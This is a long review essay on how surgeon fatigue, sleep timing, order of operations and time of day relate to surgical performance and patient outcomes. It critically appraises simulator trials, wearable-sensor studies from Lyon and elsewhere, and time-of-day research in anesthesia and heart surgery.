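This roughly even split between harm and no effect is what we would expect if fatigue does some harm and each study had about an even chance of detecting it. If fatigue had no effect, we would expect about as many studies to report an improvement as a deterioration. Only Schlosser's study reported an improvement, and practice is a likely explanation. The count probably exaggerates how often fatigue does harm, though, because researchers may be less inclined to publish studies that find no effect, and a study with many measures has many chances of a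 false positive. The reviewers also left out measures of time, because a surgeon may finish faster through practice or carelessness. A study in which tired surgeons were only slower would have counted as showing no effect.

Researchers can guard against practice effects by training people until they stop improving or by testing a comparison group. Amirian's surgeons had to reach a set standard twice within five consecutive attempts. Lehmann's group tested 13 medical students alongside 17 residents working a 24-hour shift. The residents had trained for five hours, and neither their speed nor their errors worsened significantly after the shift, although they had slept an average of only 2.9 hours.

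Experiments that randomly assign people to be tired or rested are more reliable than comparisons without random assignment. In *The impact of sleep deprivation on product quality and procedure effectiveness* (2005), surgeons and nurses sewed up a perforated ulcer in a foam stomach, either after 24 hours on duty or after an ordinary eight-hour day. The tired group had slept 1.5 hours in the previous day and the other group 6.5, yet Banfi and colleagues report no difference in accuracy, errors or any other measure. Tomasko's group randomly assigned 31 medical students to sleep less than two hours or at least six. The two groups' scores were similar, but the tired students found the tasks more demanding and more frustrating. They seem to have kept up by working harder, which researchers can usually only infer in real operations.

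The newest trial, *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance*, randomized the order of the tests so that practice would help the tired and rested sessions equally. It included 20 surgeons and 55 medical students. The surgeons did three exercises on a box trainer, which has real instruments, once in the morning and once at about 1 or 2 a.m., after roughly 17 hours awake. They took 192 seconds to move pegs at night, compared with 142 in the morning, and 168 seconds to cut out a circle, compared with 144. They were no slower at tying a knot and made no more errors. The researchers suggest that the surgeons moved more cautiously at night to avoid mistakes.

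Their instruments also travelled a shorter distance at night on two of the exercises, which a simulator would normally score as greater efficiency. On all three, the dominant hand moved through only about an eighth of the space it used during the day. It is hard to believe that 17 hours awake alone had so large an effect, and the device may have recorded the two sessions differently. The researchers also tested many measures without correcting for their number, so the slower times are better evidence than the hand movements.

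The hour of testing also matters. A test at 4 a.m. measures the effects of both lost sleep and the body clock's nightly low, while a test at 9.30 a.m. mostly measures the effects of lost sleep. Amirian's surgeons should therefore have done worse than Grantcharov's residents, but only the residents' performance declined, so the hour cannot explain why the two studies disagree. The residents' inexperience, harder tasks and extra hours awake probably matter more. Jacob Rosenberg co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is also unlikely to come from rival research groups.

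As in the studies of real operations, the surgeons counted as rested were sometimes short of sleep. The residents in Yi's study, one of those that found no loss, had slept only about five and a half hours a night before the "rested" test.

Coffee also complicates the results, because it may offset some of the effects of lost sleep. Some researchers banned it before the test, while others only counted cups. It could also do harm, since Banfi and colleagues cite work in which 200 milligrams of caffeine, roughly two cups of coffee, increased surgeons' hand tremor by about a third. Studies cited by Amirian found that modafinil, a prescription drug against sleepiness, improved tired doctors' memory and decision-making but not their manual skill. Amirian considers it irresponsible to rely on the drug to lengthen doctors' working hours.

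### Experience

Fatigue might impair experienced surgeons less, because they perform many movements automatically. In *Effects of Fatigue on Residents' Performance in Laparoscopy* (2015), 14 novices and 12 more experienced residents practised for eight hours and then did eight tasks before and after 24 hours on call. Both groups were slower and less accurate on most tasks after being on call, and the novices' performance declined more. On a camera-handling task, the novices' time rose from 119 to 136 seconds and the experienced residents' from 103 to 112.

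On some measures, experience gives less of an advantage than it first appears to. In a grasping and clipping task, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 82.8% among novices and from 90.8% to 87.6% among experienced residents. The share of inaccurate actions therefore rose by about two-fifths among novices and about a third among experienced residents. Much of the difference between the groups came from the experienced residents being better to begin with.

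Amirian found no loss in any of the three grades of doctor. In the box trainer trial, the surgeons' movements changed more than the students', but the surgeons had worked a real night shift and the students had only stayed up late at a simulated one. Medical Independent's *Problem of sleep deprivation in surgeons highlighted in new study* describes a Dublin study of 20 consultants and trainees, which found that experience reduced the perceived effect of lost sleep on some aspects of technical performance but not on cognitive performance. A senior surgeon who can still sew well after a bad night may be no less likely than a junior one to miss something.

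### Robotic simulators

A robotic console gives the surgeon a three-dimensional view and instruments that bend like a wrist, so results from keyhole trainers might not apply to it. In *Does sleep deprivation alter virtual reality-based robotic surgical skills?*, Cumpanas, Ferician and colleagues (2019) tested 20 residents on a simulator for the da Vinci surgical robot before and after an 18-hour overnight shift. The residents slept an average of 2.75 hours during the shift. About a week later, they did the exercises on two consecutive mornings after normal sleep.

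| Exercise | Before the shift | After the shift | Rested, first morning | Rested, next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing rings on pegs | 82 | 79 | 81 | 82 |
| Sealing and cutting small vessels | 71 | 66 | 72 | 70 |
| Sewing through a sponge | 63 | 52 | 62 | 61 |

*Average overall scores in the study by Cumpanas and colleagues; higher is better.*

After a night on call, residents' scores fell more on harder exercises, by 3 points on the easiest and 11 on the hardest, while their rested scores varied little between exercises. On the sewing exercise, collisions between instruments rose from 2.4 to 8.4 and the time taken rose from 254 to 299 seconds. Residents who had slept less than three hours lost 15 points on this exercise, compared with 9 for the others.

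The rested sessions make this design better than most, but the statistics are less convincing. The researchers report every fall in the overall score as significant, and even a rise from 0.91 to 0.95 collisions. However, individual scores varied by more than 20 points, and the researchers used a test meant for separate groups of people, which should not have detected a 3-point difference among 20 residents. The pattern fits Grantcharov's finding that performance suffered most on the hardest task, but the result needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

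Robotic help may also change how tiring a task feels. In *Can robotic assistance mitigate the negative impact of sleep deprivation*, people who had slept badly found sewing tiny vessels together by hand more demanding, but poor sleep made no difference to how demanding they found the same work with a robot. None of them had used a robot for surgery before, and they generally rated robotic sewing as harder than sewing by hand, which may have masked any effect of sleep. The ratings also do not measure how well they sewed. In both robotic studies the person controlled every movement, so neither shows how a tired surgeon would supervise an autonomous phase.

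### Short tasks and long operations

The hardest task in Grantcharov's experiment lasted less than half a minute, and the longest robotic exercise lasted about five minutes. A tired person can often stay focused for that long, since lapses become more frequent with time on task. Amirian's group wanted more than eight minutes of simulation because they thought a shorter test might miss the effect of lost sleep on dexterity. They reached 30 minutes only by repeating the same short procedure.

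A trainer also keeps the surgeon busy, because something on the screen always needs grasping, cutting or sewing, and errors are usually obvious at once. This tests dexterity well, but a surgeon who loses concentration during a long, quiet stretch of an operation makes a different kind of error, such as failing to notice slow bleeding at the edge of the view.

The few studies that measured both thinking and dexterity suggest that dexterity may hold up better under fatigue. Four of the simulator studies reviewed by Reijmerink and colleagues found that both declined with fatigue, and in three of them the cognitive decline was larger. The reviewers point out that a surgeon can tie a knot almost automatically but has to think through a decision in a complicated case. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only hand movements, as did the newest trial. None of the experiments described here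 tested sustained attention, which would require a simulated operation that lasts for hours and includes a few unexpected problems at unpredictable times.

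## Measuring fatigue in working surgeons

Hospital records can show that a surgeon worked at night but not how long the surgeon slept, and simulators test surgeons away from their patients. Wearable sensors partly address both problems. Surgeons can keep them on through ordinary weeks of work, and researchers can then compare the readings with patient outcomes.

The main example is TopSurgeons, a project at the university hospitals of Lyon, France. Between November 2020 and December 2021, 45 attending surgeons from 14 departments wore a movement sensor day and night. In the operating room they also wore a chest heart monitor, for 15 days at a time on five occasions. *Creating the optimum conditions for safe surgery*, an article in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, reports 10,974 operations in that period.

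### What sleep sensors record

A movement sensor estimates sleep from how much the wearer moves. Its accelerometer records motion many times a second, and software counts a minute as sleep when the wearer hardly moved during it and the minutes around it. Most people wear the sensor on the wrist, but surgeons have to take off wristbands to scrub their hands and forearms before operating, so the Lyon surgeons wore theirs on the ankle.

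Trackers that rely on movement alone can record lying still as sleep. Newer ones reduce this error by also measuring heart rate and breathing. *What Happens on Call Doesn’t Stay on Call* (Coleman, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) used a tracker of this newer type, worn on the wrist or upper arm. In an earlier comparison with polysomnography, the laboratory recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity during sleep, the tracker correctly identified 95% of the time people were asleep and 89% of the time they were awake. At those rates, it would record about 6.8 hours of sleep for someone who sleeps seven of eight hours in bed. For someone on call who lies down for eight hours but sleeps only three, it would record 3.4 hours, so it can slightly overstate sleep on the worst nights.

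Coleman and colleagues used a sleep tracker to follow 224 attending surgeons who handled trauma and emergency operations, recording 4,389 nights on duty in the hospital over six months. The surgeons slept 3.67 hours on those nights and 6.57 hours on others, and they did not make up the loss afterwards. Even on nights off duty, they slept 14 minutes less than other tracker users of the same age. MDedge News' *For surgeons, 1 on-call night equals 3 sleep-disrupted nights* reported an earlier study by Coleman in which sleep took three nights to return to its usual pattern. Two of the 2023 paper's authors worked for the company that makes the tracker, though the paper states that the company had no part in the study's design.

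Surgeons lose less sleep when they are on call from home. Lawson, Lancaster and colleagues (2025), in *Home Call and Sleep in Orthopaedic Surgeons*, tracked 16 attending surgeons and 14 residents for 13 months. On call, the attending surgeons slept about 36 minutes less than their usual 6.0 hours (10%), and the residents slept about 80 minutes less than their usual 6.7 hours (20%). The sleep lost in a night on call can thus range from about half an hour to nearly three hours.

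Sleep trackers also miss nights. In *Work-Related Sleep Patterns in Orthopedic Surgeons* (2025), ten surgeons and residents wore a sleep-tracking ring for two weeks, but the researchers obtained data for only 95 of the 140 nights. If surgeons forget the device or let its battery run down mostly in their busiest weeks, the averages will make their sleep look better than it was.

### Social jet lag

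The Lyon researchers studied the timing of sleep as well as its length. Midsleep is the halfway point between going to bed and getting up. Social jet lag is the difference between a person's average midsleep on workdays and on free days. According to Popular Science's *Tired?*, the chronobiologist Till Roenneberg coined the term in 2006 to convey that people live between two time zones, one set by the body clock and the other by society.

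Suppose a surgeon sleeps from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. on workdays and from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. on days off. Midsleep is 2.30 a.m. on workdays and 5 a.m. on days off, so social jet lag is two and a half hours. A colleague who sleeps from midnight to 5 a.m. on workdays and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. on days off has a midsleep of 2.30 a.m. on both, and so has no social jet lag, despite sleeping two hours less than the first surgeon before each workday.

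Lost sleep can also increase social jet lag, however, because sleeping in to catch up makes midsleep later. The Lyon surgeons slept 65 minutes longer on days off than on workdays. If they did so entirely by getting up later, their midsleep would have moved by about half an hour. Their median social jet lag was 51 minutes, so much of it may have come from catching up on sleep.

Pascal, Polazzi and colleagues published the results in JAMA Surgery in June 2026 as *Surgeon social jet lag and patient risk of major adverse events*. They had usable sleep data for 38 surgeons, covering operations on 7,117 patients, and calculated each surgeon's social jet lag over the 30 days before each operation. Within 30 days of surgery, 1,410 patients (19.8%) had a major adverse event, meaning death in hospital, a long stay in intensive care, another operation or a severe complication. Sylvia (2026) reports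 in *Regular Sleep Schedules May Improve Surgical Safety and Reduce Burnout among surgeons* that the risk was 36% higher when the surgeon's social jet lag was two hours or more than when it was under one hour (confidence interval 4% to 69%), and 45% higher than when it was one to two hours (12% to 81%).

The group with two hours or more included only 342 operations by seven surgeons. At the usual rate, about 67 of those patients would have had an adverse event. A 36% increase adds about 24 patients, with a confidence interval of 3 to 46. If one surgeon performed 100 of the operations during a bad spell and had 40 adverse events instead of 20, that could account for most of the excess.

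The researchers allowed for differences between surgeons by giving each one a separate baseline risk in their statistical model. They used random effects, which pull each surgeon's baseline towards the group average, especially for surgeons with few operations. The fixed effects in the US registry study do not do this. If a surgeon with unusually risky patients also keeps irregular hours, random effects can leave some of that extra risk in the estimated effect of social jet lag.

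The seven surgeons averaged 49 operations each in the high group, while the average surgeon performed 187 in the whole study. Most of the seven therefore probably also operated in months when their social jet lag was lower, so the comparison is partly within surgeons, which makes it more credible. But the 30-day window moves forward only a day at a time, so operations in the same week have almost the same reading, and the researchers in effect compared a few unusual months with ordinary ones. A month with late nights on days off might follow a holiday, a family crisis or a run of hard work, any of which could affect patients in other ways.

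The pattern of results also gives reason for caution. Surgeons with one to two hours of social jet lag had slightly better results than those with under an hour, with about 6% lower risk by the ratio of the two published estimates. If risk rose steadily with irregular sleep, their results should have been worse. There may be a threshold near two hours, but chance could also explain this. Night-to-night variation in midsleep, arguably a more direct measure of irregular sleep, did not predict adverse events, even when it reached an hour.

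The amount of sleep, the hours worked and the number of night shifts did not either, according to the limbic. If none of these five measures had any real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least one reached statistical significance. About a dozen papers have also used the same data, including one, summarised by the American College of Surgeons, on how a surgeon's earlier operating that day affects the next patient.

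The lack of a link with sleep duration is weak evidence that short sleep is harmless. The model tested each measure while holding the others constant, but surgeons who work more nights also tend to sleep less. A monthly average can also hide a single very short night before an operation, the subject of most research on post-call surgeons.

Burnout is another possible explanation. The eight surgeons with burnout had a median social jet lag of 75 minutes, compared with 52 for the others. Burnout could disturb a surgeon's sleep and separately make the surgeon less careful, and the researchers do not list it among the factors they adjusted for. The researchers suggest that surgeons keep regular hours, get light in the morning and monitor their own sleep. These measures are cheap, but the evidence that they would protect patients comes from only seven people.

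A randomised trial from the same project might test the idea better. Half the surgeons received six hours of coaching, monthly charts of their patients' outcomes, and training on sleep, stress and exercise, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*. The trial has finished, and the researchers are analysing the results. Because these surgeons received all three together, even a clear benefit would not show whether better sleep had caused it.

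### Heart rhythm at the first incision

Even at rest, the time between heartbeats varies slightly. *Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications* (Awtry et al., 2025) analysed this heart-rate variability, recorded by chest monitors, during the first five minutes of 793 operations by 38 surgeons.

The software separates the variation into slow and fast rhythms. The fast ones repeat every 2.5 to 7 seconds, roughly in time with breathing, and reflect the activity of the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. The slow ones repeat every 7 to 25 seconds. The LF:HF (low frequency to high frequency) ratio is the strength of the slow rhythms divided by that of the fast ones. Researchers usually interpret a higher ratio as a sign of stress because they take it to mean that the sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action, dominate.

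Since people's ratios differ widely, the researchers divided each reading by the surgeon's own median. A surgeon with a median of 7 who starts an operation at 10.5 scores 1.5, as does one with a median of 4 who starts at 6. Higher scores were associated with fewer major complications (odds ratio 0.63, confidence interval 0.41 to 0.98). Deaths and long stays in intensive care were also less common, but those differences could have been due to chance. The confidence interval for deaths was 0.03 to 1.03, which implies that very few patients died.

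Physiologists dispute whether the LF:HF ratio measures stress. The vagus nerve also contributes to the slow rhythms, so a rise in the ratio need not mean more sympathetic activity. Breathing fewer than nine times a minute shifts the breathing rhythm into the slow band and raises the ratio, although slow breathing is usually calming. Physical effort also affects the ratio. In *Which Factors Affect the Stress of Intraoperative Orthopedic Surgeons*, researchers recorded heart rhythms and brain waves during orthopaedic operations. Novices showed more of the brain waves associated with stress than they did at rest, but senior surgeons had a higher LF:HF ratio than novices at every stage. The researchers attributed the senior surgeons' higher ratio to physical demands and judged the novices to be more stressed.

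If the ratio partly reflects effort, it could be high in the first five minutes because the attending surgeon was making the incision, and low because the attending was watching a resident do it. Patients might then do better when the ratio is high because the attending was operating. A low ratio could also mean that the surgeon was sleepy or calm. The ratio cannot distinguish these explanations, so the result provides little evidence about fatigue, although it fits the idea that some arousal helps a surgeon concentrate.

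In the same setting, the Lyon researchers also measured the typical difference between one heartbeat interval and the next, which tracks vagus nerve activity more directly (Awtry, Skinner and colleagues, 2024, *A Familiar Working Environment Influences Surgeon’s Stress in the Operating Room*). It would be useful to know whether this measure also predicts complications.

A smaller study had the opposite result. Peter Dupont Grantcharov, a graduate student at Columbia University, recorded one surgeon's heart activity with a sensor shirt while experts rated videos of the surgeon's keyhole operations. The surgeon made more small mistakes, such as tearing tissue, when the readings indicated stress, according to Columbia Magazine. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Smart Shirt, Real-World Data Shine Light on Surgeon Stress* puts the increase at up to 66%.

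The two findings can both be true. Awtry's group measured the surgeon's state before most difficulties arise, while the shirt recorded it throughout the operation, so a sudden bleed could have caused both the stress and the next mistake. The shirt study also counted small mistakes rather than complications, and its results from one surgeon may not apply to others. CORDIS advises hospitals to help surgeons manage stress, but that advice is hard to justify from Awtry's study, which linked more of the supposed stress signal to fewer complications.

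### Reaction tests, eye tracking and brain waves

None of these sensors measures attention. The psychomotor vigilance test does, but it occupies the surgeon's eyes and one hand for ten minutes, and a scrubbed surgeon would have to leave the sterile field to take it. Surgeons could take it before the first operation or, if they give up part of their break, between cases. Trauma News reports that four trauma surgeons managed to take a different test, of the ability to plan and control attention, on a phone every morning for 50 days. In a registered study, Veeva's *sleep and performance in surgeons*, surgeons are due to perform a task that requires ignoring distracting information, both before and after operations.

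No study described so far shows that a surgeon's reaction time in the morning predicts how that day's patients fare. A morning reaction-time test would also raise many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that surgeons are seriously impaired on ten mornings in 100, and that the test detects eight of those ten but also fails rested surgeons one time in ten. Over those 100 mornings, it would flag impaired surgeons eight times and rested ones nine times. Comparing surgeons with their own rested scores would help, because reaction times differ so much between people, but the hospital would first need to find mornings when they were rested. A surgeon who passes at 7.30 a.m. may be much less alert by late afternoon.

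Eye tracking can monitor surgeons without interrupting them. Cameras can follow blinking, gaze and the slow eyelid closure that comes with drowsiness, a sign that researchers have used mainly in drivers. Tracking is harder in open surgery, because the surgeon looks down, often through magnifying glasses, and bright lamps change pupil size regardless of fatigue. It works better in keyhole surgery, where the surgeon faces a screen, and better still at a robotic console, where the surgeon's eyes stay at a fixed viewer. However, gaze can miss lapses in attention, because a surgeon can look straight at slow bleeding without noticing it. Researchers have used eye tracking on surgeons mostly to study skill and mental load, and whether it can predict harm to patients appears to be untested.

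Electroencephalography, the recording of brain waves through electrodes on the scalp, also works while the surgeon is scrubbed, and the orthopaedic researchers collected 265 records this way. But electrical signals from jaw and forehead muscles, and from the instruments that seal vessels with current, can interfere with the recording. Studies on keyhole-surgery simulators suggest that repeated exercises can cause both brain-wave signs of fatigue and more errors. In the orthopaedic study, the brain-wave signals rose with longer operations and heavier blood loss, but this may have reflected difficulty as much as tiredness. The researchers did not test whether the signals were linked to complications.

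Heart monitors are the most practical of these devices during an operation because the chest strap stays under the gown. *Heart rate variability as a measure of mental stress in surgery*, a systematic review, includes a study of four neurosurgeons clipping aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery of the brain. Their heart rate variability was lowest at the moment of clipping, the most dangerous step. Variability evidently responds to what the surgeon is doing, so it is hard to use as a measure of fatigue. A tired surgeon's readings at a dangerous moment may look much like a rested surgeon's. Mayo Clinic's *Surgeons As High-Performance Athletes* describes a study that pairs chest-strap readings from heart surgeons with colleagues' ratings of recordings, which should show whether the readings track how well a surgeon operates.

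### Asking the surgeon

The simplest tool is a question, which a nurse can ask a scrubbed surgeon at any time. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). In *The impact of 24-h shift on cardiac anesthesia fellows* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), 18 anesthesiologists rated themselves 6.3 on average before a 24-hour shift and 7.9 after it. They noticed that they had become sleepier but appeared to overestimate how long they had slept. They estimated 6.25 hours, while their wristbands recorded 4.8, although these were consumer devices and could have been wrong.

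*Insomnia*, a review of residents' sleep, found an average of 6.6 hours in studies that used questionnaires and 6.1 in studies that used trackers, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets of studies involved different residents, so the comparison does not show whether individuals judge their own sleep correctly.

Coleman and colleagues asked surgeons every day how rested they felt. After a night on duty, the average answer fell only one step, from "moderately rested" to "slightly rested", although the surgeons had lost nearly half their sleep. On 76% of all days, surgeons said they were moderately rested or worse. A hospital that kept surgeons from operating on such days would cancel most of its operations. A rule that barred only surgeons who reported feeling less rested than that would probably miss those who, like Van Dongen's volunteers, had stopped noticing the effects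 of weeks of short sleep.

### Who would see the readings

Surgeons in these studies volunteered, and the researchers studied the readings by group. In the American study, the surgeons registered with the tracker's app under pseudonyms. If a hospital monitored its own surgeons, it would know who had slept three hours before an operation and would have to decide whether to intervene. Surgeons who expected to lose cases, or to have the data used against them in a lawsuit after a complication, would have a reason not to wear the device on nights when they expected little sleep.

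Keeping the readings private would remove that reason, but only the tired surgeon could then act on them. A colleague could instead receive the readings and advise the surgeon without reporting to management, though this has not been tested in surgery. Social jet lag would be especially awkward to monitor because calculating it requires knowing when surgeons go to bed on their days off.

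## Time of day and the order of operations

Hospitals record when each operation starts and who performs it, so researchers can study time of day in far more patients than they can with sleep trackers or simulators. In the Lyon project, patients later on the list fared better than earlier ones, the opposite of what would be expected if surgeons tired over a working day.

### First and later operations in Lyon

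Dagnino, Polazzi and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of the Surgeon's First Operation of the Day on Patient Outcomes*, analyzed 7,979 planned operations by 44 attending surgeons. For each operation, they added up the minutes, from incision to closure, that the surgeon had already spent operating that day. The total was zero for the 3,838 operations that were the surgeon's first of the day.

Of these first patients, 20.7% had a major adverse event within 30 days, compared with 12.5% of later patients. This was the same composite outcome as in the study of social jet lag. After adjustment, later patients had a relative risk of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.76 to 0.95), and their absolute risk was 3.1 percentage points lower.

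| Minutes already operated that day | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (first operation) | 1 (reference) | – |
| Up to 30 | 0.90 (0.73 to 1.12) | −2.0 |
| 30 to 90 | 0.81 (0.68 to 0.95) | −4.0 |
| More than 90 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.98) | −2.9 |

*Risk of an adverse event in the study by Dagnino and colleagues.*

The differences among the three later groups are small relative to their confidence intervals, so all three could have the same risk. Patients whose surgeon had already operated for more than 90 minutes did no worse than the others, but that group includes both second cases in mid-morning and fourth or fifth cases late in the day.

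The first patient's disadvantage was clearest in digestive and endocrine surgery. First patients also did worse in orthopedics, urology and gynecology, though those differences could have been due to chance. There was no disadvantage in heart and chest surgery, but only 388 of those operations came later in the day, which could have been too few to detect a modest effect.

### Warm-up or scheduling

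Dagnino and colleagues suggest that surgeons, like athletes, perform better after warming up. They would like hospitals to set aside a room where surgeons can practice on a simulator before the first case. They cite a randomized trial in which a short practice session improved performance on a simulator, and reviews that found benefits from warming up for trainees and from rehearsing the specific procedure. They suggest that heart and chest surgeons gain less because their operations are long and their patients are at high risk whatever the surgeon does.

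Surgeons also tend to schedule difficult cases first. First operations in Lyon lasted 124.6 minutes on average, and later ones lasted 72.3. First patients had slightly more coexisting illnesses, and 18% of them were having heart or chest surgery, compared with 9% of later patients.

Some operations take all day, so they are always the first of the day. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a pancreas on Monday, with a 40% risk of an adverse event, and does four hernia repairs on Tuesday, with a 5% risk each. The average risk is 22.5% for this surgeon's first patients of the day and 5% for the later ones, even though warm-up and fatigue play no part. Comparing surgeons with themselves removed most of the distortion in the studies of night work, but it doesn't help here because the same surgeon does both kinds of operation.

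The researchers therefore built a score for each patient's risk from the records of patients whom the same surgeons treated the following year, using age, other illnesses, the type and complexity of the operation, and the kind of anesthesia. Adjusting for this score and for the surgeon shrank the gap between first and later patients from 8.2 points to 3.1. If the score captured only about five-eighths of the difference in risk between the two groups, scheduling would explain the whole gap. That is possible, because a surgeon who arranges a list knows things the score doesn't include, such as scarring from earlier surgery or a tumor against a large vessel.

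Complications make operations longer, so adjusting for the length of the operation would not solve the problem. Dagnino and colleagues instead split the operations at the median length of 67 minutes and found that the disadvantage for first patients was larger in the shorter operations. This is some evidence for a warm-up effect, since a surgeon has time to settle into a three-hour operation but not into a 40-minute one.

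Two other results fit the scheduling explanation better. The estimated risk kept declining from the first case to the second, the third and beyond, as it would if lists ran from hardest to easiest. A warm-up should produce a single drop after the first case. The first patient's disadvantage also appeared only when the surgeon's list began before noon. A warm-up effect should appear in afternoon lists too, because a surgeon who starts at 1 p.m. has had no more practice that day than one who starts at 8 a.m., unless a morning in the clinic counts as warming up.

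Scheduling could also hide fatigue. If the easiest patients come last and the analysis doesn't fully adjust for differences in patient risk, operating later in the day will look safer than it is, and a modest loss of skill over the day could go undetected.

Studies of a single procedure reduce the problem of case mix, but their results vary. Dagnino and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first cataract operation of the day took longer than the rest. Later patients did worse in bypass surgery on a beating heart, which is technically harder, but not in the usual kind with a heart-lung machine. Endoscopists find fewer polyps as the day goes on, though searching for polyps is a different task from operating.

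Bailey, Lehman and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Surgical Scheduling on Outcomes in Lumbar Laminectomy*, examined 554 operations to relieve pressure on nerves at a single level of the lower back. Complications followed 33.6% of operations that began between 7 and 9 a.m. and 48.0% of those that began between 9 and 11 (odds ratio 1.69, confidence interval 1.02 to 2.81). If surgeons benefited from a warm-up, the later operations should have had fewer complications. But start time doesn't always reflect the order of cases, and Bailey and colleagues note that some of the 9 a.m. operations may have been first cases that started late. Chance is also a reasonable explanation, because they compared five later periods with the early morning and only this one differed significantly.

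A trial could settle this by randomly assigning mornings to a warm-up or no warm-up. To detect a fall from 20.7% to 17.6% with 80% power, it would need roughly 5,000 first operations, which the Lyon surgeons would perform in about a year and a half. That is feasible, and the warm-up would take only a few minutes on a simulator.

### Waiting between operations

If surgeons warm up, they might also cool down during a long wait. Another Lyon paper, *Influence of a surgeon's exposure to operating room turnover delays* (Pasquer, Cordier and colleagues, 2024), examined delays in 8,844 planned operations. The researchers had a different mechanism in mind, that waiting irritates and stresses surgeons.

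Of all operations, 4.0% started more than an hour behind schedule. Adverse events followed 21.6% of these, compared with 14.4% of the others. When more than an hour passed between closing one patient and making the first incision in the next, 13.9% of patients had an adverse event, compared with 5.3% when the gap was shorter.

After adjustment, the rate was 12.1% for patients whose surgeon had experienced either kind of delay and 8.9% for those whose surgeon had not, a relative risk of 1.37 (confidence interval 1.06 to 1.85).

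Waits of more than an hour are hard to call delays, because they preceded 71.4% of the operations that followed another case. Operations after such waits make up 2,955 of the 3,129 that the combined measure counts as delayed. So the result mostly reflects the better outcomes of the minority of patients whose operations began within an hour of the previous one. The gap between operations includes the time to anesthetize and position the next patient, which takes longer when the patient is frail or the operation is complex. Patients who were ready within the hour were probably having simpler surgery. The adjustment used the same kind of risk score as the study of first operations.

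Late starts are closer to what most people mean by a delay, but the adjusted evidence on them is thinner. The only clear result for late starts alone was a higher risk of another operation after delays of more than two hours (relative risk 1.83, confidence interval 1.00 to 2.99). Pasquer and colleagues write that the causal mechanism is unclear, which fits their data better than their claim to have established "a direct link" between delays and outcomes.

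### Anesthesia in the late afternoon

The best-known finding on time of day and surgery concerns anesthesia. In *Time of day effects on the incidence of anesthetic adverse events*, Wright, Phillips-Bute and colleagues (2006) analyzed a database of problems reported by staff at Duke Hospital in North Carolina. The predicted probability of an adverse event rose from 1.0% for operations that started at 9 a.m. to 4.2% for those that started at 4 p.m.

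This increase, from 1.0% to 4.2%, applies only to events that the researchers could not classify as either errors or harm. About half of these were problems with pain control. Duke Health's press release, *Time of Surgery Influences Rate of Adverse Health Events Due to Anesthesia*, reports 31 errors, 667 cases of harm, and 1,995 of these other events in 90,159 operations. Thirty-one errors in four years are too few to show whether anesthesiologists made more of them in the afternoon.

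Wright offered several explanations. The body clock has a low point between about 3 and 5 p.m., anesthesia teams change shift between 4 and 6 p.m., and patients who have waited all day without food may feel more pain or nausea. Administrative delays, such as late laboratory results or missing porters, also increased in the late afternoon. The body clock's low point is probably a minor factor, because rested people's alertness stays roughly level through the day in sleep laboratory studies. The data came from the staff's own reports, and Wright's team planned a follow-up with independent observers.

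The patient's body clock may also contribute to time-of-day differences. Warman, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *The implications of circadian rhythms for anaesthesia*, explain that it changes the effects of many anesthetic drugs, including how long pain relief lasts. In *The impact of diurnal variations on emergence delirium following general anesthesia*, 12.0% of children woke confused and agitated after morning surgery and 38.4% after afternoon surgery, a difference that surgeon fatigue is unlikely to explain.

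Later studies of other outcomes only partly support the pattern. *Time of day is associated with postoperative morbidity* (2008) covered 144,740 non-emergency operations on US veterans. Complications were more likely after starts between 4 and 6 p.m. than after earlier ones (odds ratio 1.25), and more likely still after starts between 6 and 11 p.m. (1.60). Deaths did not differ after adjustment. A non-emergency operation that starts at 8 p.m. may have been too urgent to leave until morning, in which case the patient would be sicker than the records suggest. Newswise describes a study of planned coronary bypass surgery in which researchers expected worse results at the end of the day and the week, when staff are most tired, but found no bad time to operate.

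### The patient's heart in the morning

Montaigne and colleagues claimed that heart-valve surgery is safer in the afternoon because the patient's body clock makes the heart more robust then. To replace the aortic valve, a surgeon stops the heart and clamps the aorta, usually for about an hour. The lack of blood damages the heart muscle during that time, and the returning blood damages it further.

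*Daytime variation of perioperative myocardial injury in cardiac surgery* (2017) reported that, among 596 patients, major cardiac events were half as frequent in the 500 days after afternoon surgery as after morning surgery. The researchers then randomly assigned 88 other patients to morning or afternoon surgery. The afternoon group released about a fifth less troponin T, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, according to HealthDay's *afternoon heart surgery linked to better patient outcomes*. Samples of human heart muscle also withstood a lack of oxygen better in the afternoon. Rev-Erbα, a protein that helps run cells' internal clock, was most abundant in the morning, and blocking it in mice reduced heart damage.

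The halving of cardiac events came from the observational part of the study. The randomized part measured only troponin, and a fall of a fifth in that protein does not necessarily mean fewer heart attacks. Healio (2017) reported that Montaigne and colleagues acknowledged that the link between this heart damage and later outcomes "remains correlative" and called for a large trial at several hospitals.

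Later studies have not found this benefit. The largest described here, *Time of day of cardiac surgery and postoperative outcomes in the UK* (Kitchen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), covers 24,068 planned heart operations between 2009 and 2016. Compared with starts between 7 and 10 a.m., the adjusted hazard ratio (the ratio of event rates over time) for any major cardiovascular event was 1.05 for starts between noon and 2 p.m. and 1.06 for later starts. Both confidence intervals had a lower end of 0.98, so they included 1, the value for no difference.

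Only 17% of these patients had the isolated aortic valve surgery that Montaigne studied, so a benefit limited to that operation would be diluted in the overall result. But if those patients had events as often as the rest, halving their events would still lower the overall ratio to about 0.9, which the intervals exclude. Afternoon patients also had a lower predicted risk of death than early-morning patients (2.8% against 3.2%), so any remaining difference in case mix would tend to make afternoon surgery look safer.

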